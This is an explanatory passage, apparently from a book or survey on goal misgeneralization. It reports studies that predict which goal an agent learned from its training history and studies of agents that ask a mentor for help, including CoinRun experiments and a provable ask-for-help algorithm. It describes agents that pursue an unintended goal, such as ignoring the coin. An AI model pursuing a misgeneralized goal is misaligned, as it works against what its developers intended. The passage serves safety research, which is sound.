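When a developer cannot list the distinguishing cases or train on them, how an agent was trained may still indicate which goal it has learned. Brown and Young tested this on 298 agents, the 108 described earlier and 190 others trained with a distractor object present. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

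The object scores described earlier were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs, but a developer can calculate them only after watching the agent in the new environments. Predicting the agent's choices from training history alone is harder.

Brown and Young's method for this, *latent policy gradients*, gives every object a value v. If an agent can reach objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is

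exp(v_a) / (1 + exp(v_a) + exp(v_b)),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Simulated training raises the value of the training object towards a fixed level. The values of other objects change in proportion to their similarity to it, and the method estimates these similarities from the choices of many agents.

For example, suppose an agent is trained only on a red cross. With the published estimates, the value of the red cross rises by about 2.8 if training runs until it settles. The value of a blue cross rises 63% as much and that of a red ring 25% as much, because shape counts for more than colour. The blue cross ends at about 0.57 and the red ring at about −1.34. When a maze contains both, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 58% of mazes, the red ring first in 9% and neither in 33%.

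The method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young left out the outcome in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the method. For agents with unseen training histories, the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices (lower is better) was 0.153, almost the same as the 0.151 on the fitted data and much better than the 0.368 from giving all three outcomes equal probability. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 0.207, so earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the stages raised the divergence only to 0.155.

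Brown and Young also used the method, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, to predict the choices of agents with two stages. The error was 0.185, about half that of assigning equal probability to each option.

Predictions like these could replace some of the guesswork in judging a certificate. In the example of the mouse that might follow a lamp, each goal started with a probability of 45%. Records of how similar mice turned out would be a better basis for that number. But this requires many comparable agents and a list of features that might matter. Brown and Young knew that their objects differed only in colour and shape, and they trained each agent only once, on a single kind of maze. The developer of a large language model would rarely have hundreds of comparable training runs or know in advance which features to track.

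### Agents that ask for help

An agent that can recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a supervisor what to do might avoid pursuing the wrong goal, even in cases that nobody listed. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent with the coin at the far right, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the action.

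The researchers first made the agent ask when it was uncertain what to do, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. All five rules of this kind improved the agent's results. However, it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level.

We should expect this from an agent that ignores the coin. Its action probabilities are the same wherever the coin is, so no rule based on them can detect that the coin has moved. At the wall, the agent is in a new situation, because its training levels always ended there.

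Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a network that learns what training observations have in common and flags those that differ. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen than on the raw image, where the coin takes up few pixels. Raw images may be harder because a harmless change can alter them more than moving the coin does. Brightening a whole 64-by-64-pixel colour image by 0.1 changes it by about 11 in the ℓ2 norm, while moving the coin in the earlier example changed it by only 6.1, so a detector based on that distance would flag the brightening first.

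At the same overall rate of questions, asking the expert at random clearly beat the uncertainty rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions come earlier in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

To see how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which a real developer could not do. Both far outperformed the other methods. The first took the screen as input and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the original agent's internal representation as input. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably did not include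 the coin. If so, no rule for asking that relied on that representation could detect the coin.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later found similar limits in a wider range of tasks. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random again beat more complex methods in several. In ten environments, policies trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better, so the existing methods missed many useful opportunities to ask. Among policies trained with this access, those given the raw observation outperformed those given only the agent's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments, which is consistent with the CoinRun result.

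### A guarantee for asking, and its distance

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that asks for help and provably avoids irreparable mistakes with high probability. Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to earning reward. They prove that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor over a long period while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent.

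Their agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action, and asks for help if none is close enough. The proof relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

|p(s, m(s)) − p(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, p(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, and L is a constant. If L is 0.2 per millimetre and the agent reuses advice about one spot on an X-ray for another that is 0.1 millimetres larger, the added risk is at most 0.02.

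This again requires a measurable distance that fits the task. Plaut and colleagues discuss a case where the risk of cancer jumps once a spot exceeds 3 millimetres. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres then require different treatment, so a distance based only on size violates the assumption. They argue that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need the full encoding, only the distance to the nearest earlier case.

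The number of questions can also be large. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the bound on questions grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for 10,000 steps is 1,000 questions if n is 1 and about 6,600 if n is 10. A small colour image takes thousands of numbers to describe, so a practical agent would need a much more compact description of what it sees.

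A compact representation can leave out the feature that matters. In CoinRun, if the representation omits the coin, two levels that differ only in the coin's position are at distance zero, even if the coin is overhead in one and far ahead in the other. An agent that knew the first level and measured familiarity this way would treat the second as familiar and would not ask for help.
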